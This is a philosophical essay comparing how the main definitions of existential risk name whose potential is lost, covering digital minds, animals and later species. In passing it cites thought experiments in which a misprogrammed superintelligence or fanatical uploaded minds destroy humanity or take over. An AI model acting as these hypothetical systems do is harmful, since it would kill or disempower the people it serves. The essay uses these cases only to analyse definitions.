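# Whose potential is lost? How the main definitions of existential risk word their subject

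## What these definitions are for, and the roles a being can play in them

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future, or permanently destroys most of what that future could have been. Human extinction is the obvious example. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and a small academic field now studies possible examples, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroids and artificial intelligence. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster risk office, found several definitions in use, none universally adopted.

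The main definitions of existential risk differ in whose potential, if anyone's, they describe as lost. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) refers to "humanity". *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, defines the catastrophe as a large loss of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability) and names nobody. The choice of wording makes no difference if an asteroid sterilises the planet tomorrow, but it matters once the future might contain minds that run on computers, or once someone asks where the other animals fit.

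Existential risk is easy to confuse with existential catastrophe. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out this mistake in Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who gave pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this is the chance that pandemics cause a risk of catastrophe, not the catastrophe itself.

### Why not just say extinction?

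Cotton-Barratt and Ord like the simple definition, on which an existential catastrophe is whatever ends the existence of our descendants, and they recommend the term "extinction risk" whenever extinction is the topic. But they also want a wider term, because of cases like this one. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop farming for decades and nobody survives. On the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. That seems wrong because, although the eruption was bad, the worst of the damage came thousands of years earlier, when the regime closed off every other future. After that, some event was eventually going to cause extinction.

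The other standard example is a collapse with no recovery. In Bostrom's version, the world permanently loses much of its economic and technological capability. He adds that anyone who proposes such a scenario needs to explain why the survivors would never rebuild, since one might expect them to do so eventually, even after a nuclear war. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a less dramatic case in which extreme climate change permanently leaves the Earth able to support far fewer people but doesn't change when humanity goes extinct.

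"Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures," Ord writes, and this can happen without any immediate suffering. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, who suffers nothing that day but may be harmed for life. Greaves points out that the eventual heat death of the universe guarantees humanity's extinction, so only *premature* extinction counts as an existential catastrophe.

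A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide. Writers often define it by the number or share of people killed (10 per cent of the world's population is a common figure). It differs from an existential risk mainly in that recovery may be possible. Sundaram and Mani give the Black Death as one of the few events in history on that scale, and the survivors' descendants went on to build the modern world. Ord likewise excludes a new dark age from the topic of *The Precipice*, even though it would be terrible, because people can come out of a dark age.

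Researchers mostly treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks. This works for extinction and collapse, but less well for dictatorship. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of a slide into permanent dystopia with little or no bloodshed. Anyone who measures global catastrophes in deaths would count this as an existential catastrophe but not a global one.

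### Peace, 99% and 100%

The classic argument for why recovery matters so much comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the drop from the 99% war to the 100% war was "very much greater" than the drop from peace to the 99% war, though he expected most people to say the opposite.

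Parfit thinks the step from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone is worse than the step from peace to the 99% war, even though it adds far fewer deaths. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and the 100% war kills another 80 million, about a hundredth as many. But 80 million survivors could have children. Parfit points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living sustainably for a billion years makes at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, which is more than a million times the death toll of the 99% war. On this count, nearly all the lives lost in the 100% war are those of people who would have lived later.

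The argument depends on the survivors recovering, on future lives being good on the whole, and on the absence of those lives counting as a loss. If the survivors never recover, the 99% war is itself an existential catastrophe and most of Parfit's gap disappears. Greaves lists people who reject the argument's premises. On "person-affecting" views, an outcome's badness depends on its being bad for somebody. It is then unclear how bad extinction would be, since people who are never born do not exist to be worse off. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering may not condemn extinction either. Some writers argue that an early end to humanity would be a net gain because of what humans do to other species. Greaves replies that most of these people still have a use for the wider concept, since they can dislike a permanent global dictatorship as much as anyone.

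Parfit also noticed that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, whose greatest achievements presumably lie ahead. Both groups want the future to happen, but they may want different beings in it. Happiness requires beings that can feel it, and many creatures can do so without being able to prove a theorem. It is much less obvious that a being must feel anything to prove one.

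Parfit's guess about most people holds up. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it on a British sample in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, with 80% dead in place of 99%. Among respondents who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the difference between 80% and 100% dead to be the greater one. A reminder that survivors could go on to a long future raised this to 50%, and a promise that the future would be better than today in every conceivable way raised it to 77%. When the victims were zebras, the figure was 44% without either prompt. The researchers think people focus first on the individuals who die, but do so less when the victims are zebras.

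*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 to 70% of respondents in its American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to future generations, and the pain of those who die.

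### Holder, beneficiary, counted victim

A being can have more than one role in a definition, so a definition may include animals or digital minds in one role but not in another.

The *holder of the potential* is the being or group whose survival and future possibilities the definition is about. When the catastrophe happens, the holder loses its future.

A *beneficiary* is a being whose welfare adds to or subtracts from the value of the future, whether or not it is also a holder. Despite the name, this includes a creature that spends its whole life in agony, since its misery makes the future worse.

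A *counted victim* is a being whose death counts toward a numerical threshold, such as the 10 per cent mentioned above.

Lawyers routinely deal with property that one person holds for another's benefit. Suppose two parents die and leave a house and some savings in trust for their six-year-old, with an aunt and a family friend as trustees. The trustees hold the property in their names and decide whether to sell the house and where to invest the money. The child decides nothing, but the arrangement exists for the child's welfare, and if the trustees lose the money on a foolish investment, the child ends up poor. The child is a beneficiary but not a holder, and remains the beneficiary even if a cousin replaces the aunt as a holder.

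The comparison fails in one respect, because the law obliges trustees to act for the child, while a definition of existential catastrophe puts no such duty on the holder of the potential. A writer can hold that the future at risk is humanity's, and that animal suffering makes that future worse, while still expecting humans to treat animals terribly.

An ordinary adult alive today fills all of these roles, which is probably why people rarely separate them. Someone who would have been born in the year 3000 fills only some. That person would share in humanity's potential and have a life that goes well or badly, but a war fought this year cannot kill them. People like that account for nearly all of the loss in Parfit's 100% war.

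### Sentience, moral agency and digital minds

A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Sentience does not require cleverness, since a newborn baby is sentient and, on any reasonable view, a dog is too. It is the usual requirement for being a beneficiary, because it is hard to see how things could go well or badly *for* something that feels nothing, though some philosophers think they could.

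A moral agent is a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them. *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a later remark by Parfit: "We are the animals that can both understand and respond to reasons." Babies and dogs are sentient but are not moral agents, so we don't hold them morally responsible for what they do. Philosophers disagree about whether something could be a moral agent and feel nothing. The question matters for anyone in Parfit's second camp, because progress towards a just world seems to require somebody who understands what justice is.

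A digital mind is a mind run on a computer that may be sentient. It can be either an emulation of a human brain (software that copies how a particular brain works) or an artificial system. Bostrom expects that a civilisation at technological maturity, his term for capabilities close to the maximum feasible in productivity and control over nature, could build both. His lower bound on the life that the accessible universe could support is 10³⁴ years for biological humans, and 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience if future minds run mainly on computers. The second figure is 10²⁰ times the first, so excluding digital minds would exclude nearly all of the larger total.

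Researchers have not settled whether any present AI system is sentient. There is no agreed test, and theories of consciousness differ on whether a computer program could feel anything. We can still compare the definitions by stipulating which minds in an imagined future are sentient.

### Five test cases

Real disasters change many things at once. Invented ones can hold most things still.

*Conscious successors.* Humans die out, but the conscious, flourishing artificial minds they built carry on. How the humans die doesn't matter here. Intelligence and happiness outlast the biological species, so the case separates membership of the species from the qualities that people tend to value in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats the disappearance of a species and the destruction of humanity's future potential as different claims. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health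 Care Ethics*, Émile Torres (2025) argues that "human extinction" itself has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best.

*Unconscious successors.* Humans die out, and highly capable machines that experience nothing remain. They might run an enormous economy and settle other planets. Bostrom describes such a future as wealthy yet "in a relevant sense uninhabited". These machines differ from conscious successors in sentience but not in intelligence, so a definition that gives the same result for both does not take sentience into account.

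*Exploited minds.* Humanity thrives indefinitely while keeping vast numbers of sentient digital minds or animals in misery. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) imagines trillions of artificial minds doing computational labour under terrible conditions, and classes this as a suffering risk, the risk of a future with far more suffering than exists today. The humans in this case have lost nothing, so it separates how well humanity fares from how well all other sentient beings fare.

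In *Loss of the animals*, nearly all sentient non-human animals die, while human civilisation survives and recovers. Chickens alone outnumber people, so more individuals die than in Parfit's 100% war. The case distinguishes the deaths that occur from the deaths a definition counts, and a catastrophe for sentient life on Earth from a catastrophe for the human future.

*Later species.* Humans die out, and millions of years later another species on Earth becomes intelligent. This case separates the human line from intelligent life on Earth in general, and it adds a very long gap in which Earth has no intelligent life. Bostrom thinks this could conceivably happen in the billion or so years available, but that it is very far from certain, and less likely if the catastrophe also kills the great apes and our other close relatives. Unlike the artificial successors, the new species was also neither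 built nor taught by humans.

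## Who counts as Earth-originating intelligent life in Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, kept the reference to annihilation and added one to desirable development. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote of risks that threaten Earth-originating intelligent life with "premature extinction" or with the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Other writers still quote the 2013 wording, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review article in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, repeats it almost exactly.

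Between 2002 and 2013, Bostrom changed the subject of his definition less than the words around it. The 2013 definition includes the word "premature", meaning before technological maturity. It therefore excludes the case of a civilisation that runs out of resources after an astronomically long time, having realised a good part of its potential. In 2002, Bostrom had to explain separately that this would not be an existential disaster.

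Bostrom's 2013 definition drops the word "adverse", which changes how it treats extinctions that are not so bad. In 2002 he allowed that collective suicide would not be an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. In 2013 he says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and that every premature extinction of humanity counts, including any that are "relatively benign". The other addition is "desirable", which makes machine consciousness and animal welfare relevant, but it concerns what would make the future good, not whose future it is.

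Immediately after his 2002 definition, Bostrom describes an existential risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled". He switches between "humankind" and "Earth-originating intelligent life" throughout that paper, and does so again in the 2013 paper. In 2002 he sorts existential disasters into four kinds. He defines "bangs", the sudden ones, as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, but says that "crunches", in which human life continues but development permanently stalls, thwart the potential "of humankind". He also says that a global risk affects the whole of humankind "(and our successors)".

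It is natural to use "humanity" and "Earth-originating intelligent life" interchangeably today, because humans are the only Earth-originating intelligent life (on the definition of "intelligent" below). If digital minds or new intelligent species emerged, the two phrases could refer to different groups, and it would matter which one Bostrom meant.

### "Earth-originating"

The phrase covers any line of intelligent beings that began on Earth, wherever its members live now. If people settle Mars, their grandchildren will count even if they have never seen Earth. Visitors from another star would not count, even if they lived on Earth. Bostrom relies on this when he argues that a civilisation with many self-sustaining space colonies could survive any disaster confined to a single planet. Greaves also thinks that "physical location has no intrinsic moral importance".

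*A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) rewords the extinction half of the definition as the permanent extinction of "all intelligent life on Earth", rather than of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Read literally, this would count a successful evacuation to Mars as an extinction. The slip doesn't affect the essay's argument, because Torres was reclassifying risks by their reach and severity and had expressly set aside the question of the definition's subject.

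The definition does exclude intelligent life that originated elsewhere in the universe. In 2002 Bostrom lists conquest by a hostile alien civilisation, in the far future, among the existential disasters. Intelligent life would continue in that scenario, and might even do well, but it would not be Earth-originating. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom mentions but does not explore a more extreme class of risk, which would destroy the capacity of our whole region of the universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. The definition therefore concerns the loss of one branch of intelligent life, and a person who cared only about intelligence as such would want a different definition.

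Earth-originating intelligent life does not have to descend from humans. A species that evolved from raccoons would also count. Machines are slightly trickier, since engineers might assemble one on Mars. But a settler's grandchild born on Mars counts only because we trace the family back to Earth, and it is hard to see why we should not trace a machine back through its makers in the same way.

### "Intelligent"

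Bostrom's 2002 paper does not define "intelligent". In note 13 of the 2013 paper, he takes it to mean capable of developing "language, science, technology, and cumulative culture". Cumulative culture is knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to.

The word "capable" includes people who have not yet developed science. Humans fifty thousand years ago had no physics, but they had the sort of minds that eventually produced it. The test also has to apply to groups. No single person ever developed a language and a science alone, and a newborn baby can do neither, so testing each individual would exclude everyone the definition is meant to cover.

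"Capable of developing" makes better sense as a test of abilities that a population already has, even if it has not used them. Several million years ago our ancestors were apes with no language, and in a sense they did develop all four items on the list, by evolving into us. If the test counted whatever a creature's distant descendants might evolve into, chimpanzees would pass, and so might most animals with a backbone, which would leave almost nothing excluded.

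"Technology" is another weak point. Bostrom's 2009 paper uses the word very broadly, for all useful information that passes between individuals through culture, and gives language as an example. Chimpanzees who learn from their elders to crack nuts with stones have some technology in this sense. They still don't meet note 13's criteria, because Bostrom joins the four items with "and", and chimpanzees are not known to have science.

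The note does not require the ability to feel. A machine that spoke, did research and handed on its results would count as intelligent even if it had no experiences, and a cow would not, although it can suffer.

### "Life"

Life in the ordinary biological sense involves cells and metabolism, and a computer program has neither. If Bostrom meant the word that way, "life" alone would exclude digital minds, and "Earth-originating" and "intelligent" would hardly matter for them.

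In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) explains that by "humanity" he does not mean the biological species. He says that if we were to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines", this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be if the quality of life of "those new life forms" were far inferior to that of humans. His term "life forms" here includes intelligent machines.

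The academic papers support the same reading as the short guide for general readers, which is weak evidence on its own for the meaning of a technical term. In a note to the 2009 paper, Bostrom says that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* may not be a disaster if by then we have developed "new forms of intelligent life" that carry on what we valued. In the 2013 paper, he estimates how many descendants we could have in total. One estimate assumes that minds run mainly on computers, so software minds are among the descendants. He also says that a civilisation of superintelligent machines could count as technologically mature.

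The 2002 paper is less clear. It defines a bang as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and it lists a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than any human, among the bangs. In Bostrom's example, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But the machine is extremely intelligent, was made on Earth, and is still working on the problem after that person is dead.

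The same failure also appears under "shrieks", in which some form of posthumanity comes about but achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of greatly enhanced beings that we might one day become. In another note, he considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back forever, and says it would have to be quite limited to avoid counting "as some form of posthumanity" itself.

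So the machine's survival does not prevent an extinction in the list of bangs, but the machine may count as the survivor in the other list. A simple explanation is that Bostrom drew up the list of bangs with humankind in mind. A more complicated one, which he doesn't give, is that a giant calculator is not alive but a richer sort of superintelligence would be. His texts from 2009 and 2013 are clearer, and "life" in them includes machines.

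### What is wrong with the species

One reason Bostrom gives for not defining humanity as *Homo sapiens* is that we have no grounds to think that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". Biologists often separate species by whether two populations can interbreed. Suppose parents edit their children's genes against disease, and after a thousand years nobody alive could have a child with someone from today. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct by that criterion, even though nobody had died early and cultural life had continued.

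Bostrom goes further and says permanently preventing any such change to human biology may be an existential catastrophe. A world government that kept *Homo sapiens* healthy but biologically unaltered until the sun burned out might therefore have destroyed humanity's potential.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, makes the same case against defining the subject as our species. Torres imagines that natural selection turns us, over millions of years, into *Gedanken experimentus*, a species wiser, fitter, cleverer and more altruistic than ours. Anyone who equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of our species has to call this a catastrophe, though it looks like very good news. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction and agrees that Bostrom's wording avoids it.

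In the 2009 paper, Bostrom distinguishes two ways the human species can end, by turning into something else or by dying out "without any meaningful replacement or continuation". Anyone who accepts the argument about value needs to worry only about the second.

This is a good argument against drawing the line at the species, but a much weaker one for drawing it around a planet. The planet where someone's ancestors evolved does not obviously track what we have reason to value either, and Bostrom himself says that intelligence may be necessary for a desirable future but is not sufficient. If value were all that mattered, a future led by kind aliens should count as much as one led by our own kind descendants.

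The 2013 paper contains material for a different justification. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases our concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a shared project, and who thinks continuity with the past matters to such a project as it does to a single life. Bostrom adds that we may have duties to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that we do not want to be the failing link in the chain of generations. These reasons would favour our descendants over aliens, and also over any other intelligent species that evolved on Earth, such as a new species of raccoon.

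### An extinct humanity and its replacement

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom states that by "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life. A few lines later, he considers whether a new intelligent species might evolve to fill the niche left by "an extinct humanity". Under his definition, the new species would belong to the category that has supposedly died out, because it would be intelligent and would have evolved on Earth.

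On a literal reading, then, the later-species case delays the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life but does not permanently destroy it. Humans die out, and another species develops science some millions of years later. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief", because a mature civilisation would have billions of years to make use of the universe. A literal reader could conclude that an asteroid which killed every human had done little lasting harm, provided a suitable species evolved afterwards.

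Bostrom does not conclude this. He says that a successor species might lack the qualities we value, and that he will count every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe in any case.

A defender of the literal reading could try to agree with him by counting the gap itself as extinction. If every flying animal died tomorrow and a new sort of bat took to the air ten million years later, we could say that flying animals had gone extinct and then come back. In the same way, Earth-originating intelligent life would have gone extinct when the last human died, even if another intelligent species evolved later. This makes the 2013 text consistent, but it gives too much weight to timing. Suppose the new species becomes intelligent a century before the last human dies. Earth then has intelligent life throughout, so there is no extinction. If the species becomes intelligent two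 centuries later than that, there is an existential catastrophe, even though hardly anything of value depends on the delay.

The alternative is to interpret the phrase in terms of descent, so that humanity means *Homo sapiens* and whatever it evolves into, merges with or builds. The later species is a cousin of ours, not a descendant, so its success would not fulfil humanity's potential, and human extinction would be an existential catastrophe.

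The 2009 paper directly supports this, since Bostrom writes there that the fate of a substitute species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity". The remark is not decisive, because he had not yet defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life. He may have meant only that a substitute species would not be human.

Bostrom's different treatment of machines and new species is better evidence. Neither is guaranteed to have the qualities we value. Yet he says that whether our replacement by machines is an existential catastrophe depends on how good their lives are, while he counts replacement by a new species as an existential catastrophe in any case, even if a relatively benign one. A concern for value alone cannot explain the difference, but descent can, since we would have made the machines and would have had nothing to do with the new species. In all of the acceptable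 routes in the FAQ, we are the ones who evolve into something, merge with it or replace ourselves.

The main evidence that Bostrom did not mean only humanity and its descendants is his wording. If he had, "Earth-originating" would be an odd choice, because all of humanity's descendants originate on Earth anyway. Convergence Analysis prefers "humanity or its descendants" for this reason, and points out that a second intelligent species could also appear without any extinction. Humanity might leave Earth while the planet was still habitable, and another intelligent species might evolve there. If the emigrants later died out, Earth-originating intelligent life would not be extinct under a literal reading, because the new species would still exist.

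Bostrom therefore probably meant humanity and its descendants, but his phrase does not specify descent. Whether descent is required can change which risks take priority. Suppose a virus that infects only people and an asteroid that would also kill the apes and every other large land animal each have a one in a thousand chance of killing every human. Assume, for illustration, that a new technological species would eventually appear in 40% of cases after the virus and 5% of cases after the asteroid. If descent is required, each disaster carries an existential risk of one in a thousand. On a literal reading that ignores temporary gaps, the new species would also count, so the risk is 0.6 in a thousand for the virus and 0.95 in a thousand for the asteroid, about 58% higher.

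### Digital minds, apes, dolphins and chickens

Capable digital minds can hold the potential. Examples include an emulated physicist and an artificial system that could build a science and a culture with others like it. If humans died out but conscious, flourishing machines carried on, humanity in Bostrom's sense would not be extinct. Some later writers are more cautious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* classifies the biological extinction of humans as existential only on the stated assumption that humanity's prospects would disappear with them.

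Unconscious successors also qualify, because the criterion in note 13 is what a being can develop, not whether it feels anything. Bostrom classifies a takeover by machines that lack consciousness as an existential catastrophe, but under "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity and then wastes it, rather than under human extinction. This classification fits the view that the machines inherit the potential and squander it, but does not quite prove that the machines are humanity. Humans may have reached maturity before the machines replaced them, in which case human extinction was not premature.

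Sentient but simple digital minds cannot be holders of the potential. A faithful emulation of a mouse brain, or a program that can feel distress and do little else, may suffer a great deal, but even a trillion copies of it will never develop a language. The case of the exploited minds therefore depends on how intelligent they are, though their suffering could be equally intense either way. If a thriving humanity keeps trillions of mouse-like programs in misery, the holder of the potential is doing very well. If the programs are as intelligent as physicists, they are themselves Earth-originating intelligent life, and most of the holder's members are in misery.

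Great apes do not currently meet the criteria in note 13. They have tools and some local traditions, but not science or anything like a full language. For Bostrom, they matter at most as possible ancestors of a later species. A civilisation built by that species would count only if "Earth-originating" is read literally, because it would not descend from humans.

Dolphins don't count either. They learn calls and hunting techniques from one another, which is more culture than most animals have. But they have no science, and an animal that lives in water and has no hands would struggle to start using fire.

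Farmed animals are not close to qualifying. No one has suggested that a flock of chickens could develop a cumulative culture, and their numbers don't matter because the test is about ability. The death of nearly all non-human animals would therefore leave the holder of the potential intact, so long as civilisation recovered. In 2002, Bostrom listed threats to the biodiversity of Earth's ecosphere as an example of an *endurable* global risk, alongside moderate global warming and economic recessions. A note in the 2013 paper allows that the suffering of wild animals could make humanity's future a flawed one, but that would make the animals beneficiaries of the potential rather than holders of it.

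### Torres's chimpanzees and zealots

Torres objects that "intelligent life" is unclear. If a volcanic winter lasting decades killed every human but some chimpanzees survived, would Earth-originating intelligent life have survived? Chimpanzees do worse than humans on IQ tests, but they are surely intelligent, and excluding them might be too anthropocentric.

The complaint about clarity is valid against the 2002 wording, which Torres quotes, but Bostrom had answered it in note 13 two years before Torres wrote. He wrote that the surviving chimpanzees are not intelligent in the relevant sense, so intelligent life has gone extinct, at least for the time being.

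The worry about anthropocentrism remains even with the note, because language, science, technology and cumulative culture are a fair summary of what humans are unusually good at. Still, the list consists of abilities, not species, so a machine or an alien could meet it. It is also reasonable for Bostrom to require these abilities, since he measures potential partly by technological maturity. The list is not evidence that beings without these abilities matter less, and Bostrom does not use it that way.

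Torres's other objection is the Problem of Bad Extinction. Torres imagines that someone copies a conscious human mind onto a computer, where it thinks far faster than we do. It clones itself into a large population, which soon works out how to make itself superintelligent. The original person was a religious extremist, and all the copies share those beliefs. They destroy humanity, then colonise the cosmos, develop marvellous technology and live happily from then on. Torres says that on Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred, since Earth-originating intelligent life is flourishing, even though "our entire lineage" has met a violent end.

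Bostrom discussed a similar case in 2002, in which a single upload makes itself vastly more intelligent than everyone else and takes over, so that the future reflects the wishes of one egoist. He calls this a shriek, because such a world might achieve only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. The zealots' civilisation can therefore count as an existential catastrophe without any change to the definition's subject, as long as it is a poor one, and most people would probably judge a cosmos full of identical fanatics to be poor.

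Torres has ruled out that reply by stipulating that everything else goes well. Given that stipulation, the objection is sound, because Bostrom's definition doesn't count the case as an existential catastrophe. Defenders of Bostrom can say that the zealots committed the worst massacre in history without destroying the future. That is hard to reconcile with the 2002 list of bangs, which gives a superintelligence that annihilates humankind as an example of extinction. Defenders can also dispute the word "lineage". The zealots are copies of a human mind, including its memories, so our lineage survived if copying and building count as descent.

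Sauchelli writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that philosophers who discuss existential risks rarely say who "we" are, and that they need an account of "us" that includes our descendants but excludes dangerous AI. For biological successors, Sauchelli suggests looking for both ancestry and relevantly similar minds, as in a species that arises from ours after environmental damage and still speaks some of our languages and appreciates most of our culture.

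An ancestry test excludes the later species, even if it might have enjoyed Mozart. The test is less useful for Torres's zealots, whose minds are similar to ours because they came from a human mind. If ancestry has to be biological, the test excludes the zealots, but it also excludes the kind and flourishing machines in the case of the conscious successors. If copying a mind counts as ancestry, the test includes the zealots too, because descent distinguishes our machines from somebody else's but not good machines from bad ones.

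Torres tentatively suggests defining the threatened group as "our current population or any future population that we care about". Under this definition, becoming *Gedanken experimentus* would not be a catastrophe, because we would be glad to do so, but being wiped out by the zealots would be, because we would not want that. The definition would also be far more open to animals than note 13 is, since it would include chickens if we care about their future.

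The weakness is that membership now depends on whom we care about. Torres adds in a note that populations we *would* care about if we knew of them should count as well, but this still leaves out populations we know about and don't care about. If people ran trillions of suffering programs and did not care about them, the definition would give them no reason to include those programs.

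## How Bostrom's "desirable future development" brings in machine consciousness and animal welfare

Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to intelligent life's potential for "desirable future development." A cow doesn't meet his test for intelligence, and neither does a program that can feel distress but do little else, so neither can hold this potential. However, their welfare can affect whether humanity's future is desirable. Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe show where the word "desirable" matters.

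In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering. In *flawed realization*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them. Bostrom includes this last class mainly for completeness, since he thinks we can influence what happens after maturity only by reaching it in good condition.

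The first two classes have purely descriptive criteria, namely whether humanity has died out and whether its technology has stopped improving. The other two require a value judgment, because "dismally" means that the future allows only a small part of the value it could have had, and someone has to decide what is valuable. Bostrom compares the concept to democracy. We can tell that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy without a value judgment, but we may need one to classify some actual governments.

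What happens to cows or simple programs therefore has no bearing on whether a disaster counts as extinction or stagnation, unless it causes the disaster. If every pollinating insect died, farming and then civilisation might collapse, but the existential catastrophe would be the collapse, and the insects' deaths would be its cause. The welfare of animals and simple programs counts only in the last two classes, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, where someone has to judge how good the future is.

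Bostrom's definition gives some lopsided results. If humanity stopped at roughly today's technology, gave up farming animals, and lived comfortably until the Earth became uninhabitable, that would count as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, however content everybody was. If humanity reached technological maturity but kept trillions of animals in cages, whether that was an existential catastrophe would depend on how much the animals' misery matters.

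Bostrom says an existential catastrophe might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. An example could be an extinction that prevented an endless future of exploited minds. The misery of those minds would affect whether the extinction was good or bad overall, but not whether it counted as an extinction.

### Machines that feel nothing

Bostrom classes the case of unconscious successors as an "unconsummated realization" rather than an extinction. This is the kind of flawed realization in which humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. In the other kind, "ephemeral realization", a brief period of value is followed by an unavoidable decline. His 2013 paper discusses unconscious successors in only a few lines and refers readers to an earlier paper.

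In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how such a world could come about without anybody wanting it. Some people upload their minds to computers and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that can buy time from a specialist arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic, and it soon outsources its language and personal decisions too. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient competitors. The result may be a rich and busy economy of modules with no conscious minds.

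Bostrom supports his verdict on this world with things we already believe. We value companies and states only for what they do for people, and we don't think it wrong to erase computer code. A surgeon who removes a malfunctioning part of a brain does not wrong that part. So if everything in the modules' economy resembles a company or computer code, nobody in it has any welfare.

Bostrom says this world is valueless because it lacks even "the right kind of machines", meaning conscious ones. He is explicit that the replacement of biological humans is not the reason, since it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. Conscious and unconscious successors can therefore get opposite verdicts based solely on the word "desirable", since both are intelligent and come from Earth.

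The judgment about the unconscious successors also does not depend on whose potential it is. Someone who denies that the machines are part of humanity will still see an existential catastrophe, because on that view humanity has died out, either before maturity (human extinction) or after it (probably subsequent ruination).

It depends on a theory of value, however. In 2013 Bostrom says there would "(arguably)" be no morally relevant beings in such a future. People in Parfit's second camp, who care about the sciences and the arts more than a sum of happiness, might think that a galaxy of mathematicians who felt nothing had achieved a good deal. The definition is compatible with their view, because whoever applies it decides what is desirable.

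For Bostrom, consciousness alone does not make a future desirable. In another of his 2004 scenarios, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive drudgery, aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, friendship, sport and love have disappeared because they brought no economic advantage. The 2013 paper also describes undesirable futures with far less consciousness than the available resources could have supported, and others full of very happy minds that lack some other crucial ingredient.

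The people who keep their hobbies do not have to die out either. They might survive without any fall in their numbers while controlling an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. They would have lost nothing they had, but the future could still be a flawed realization, because the standard is how much value all the available resources could have produced.

### Note 23 and the wild animals

In note 23 of the 2013 paper, Bostrom says that we might have responsibilities to non-human beings as well as to our ancestors and descendants. He writes that if helping animals that suffer in the wild is an important value, then reaching technological maturity in a way that "fails to produce such aid could count as flawed realization".

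Bostrom hedges this with "might", "if" and "could", and he does not say that the value *is* important. But the note concerns suffering that humans did not cause, so it allows that a civilisation could fail by doing nothing. If that is a possible failure, then causing the suffering, as with the exploited minds, is surely one too. The note also mentions possible extraterrestrial animals, so the beneficiaries need not originate on Earth, although the holders of the potential must.

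The later paper *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) keeps animal welfare more separate from humanity's potential. It describes the overall goal as a future that achieves humanity's potential for desirable development while being "considerate to beings of all kinds" whom our choices may affect. It seems that humanity could achieve its potential in this sense without being considerate, whereas on note 23's approach a lack of consideration could mean that humanity had not realised its potential.

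It is also unclear what helping wild animals would involve. Note 23 cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose *The Meat Eaters* (2010) asks whether we ought to arrange the gradual extinction of carnivorous species, and replace them with herbivorous ones, if we could. Someone who answers yes would see the disappearance of lions as part of the aid, while someone who values lions, or wild nature as it is, would see it as part of the damage. Both could use Bostrom's definition and still disagree about which futures were flawed.

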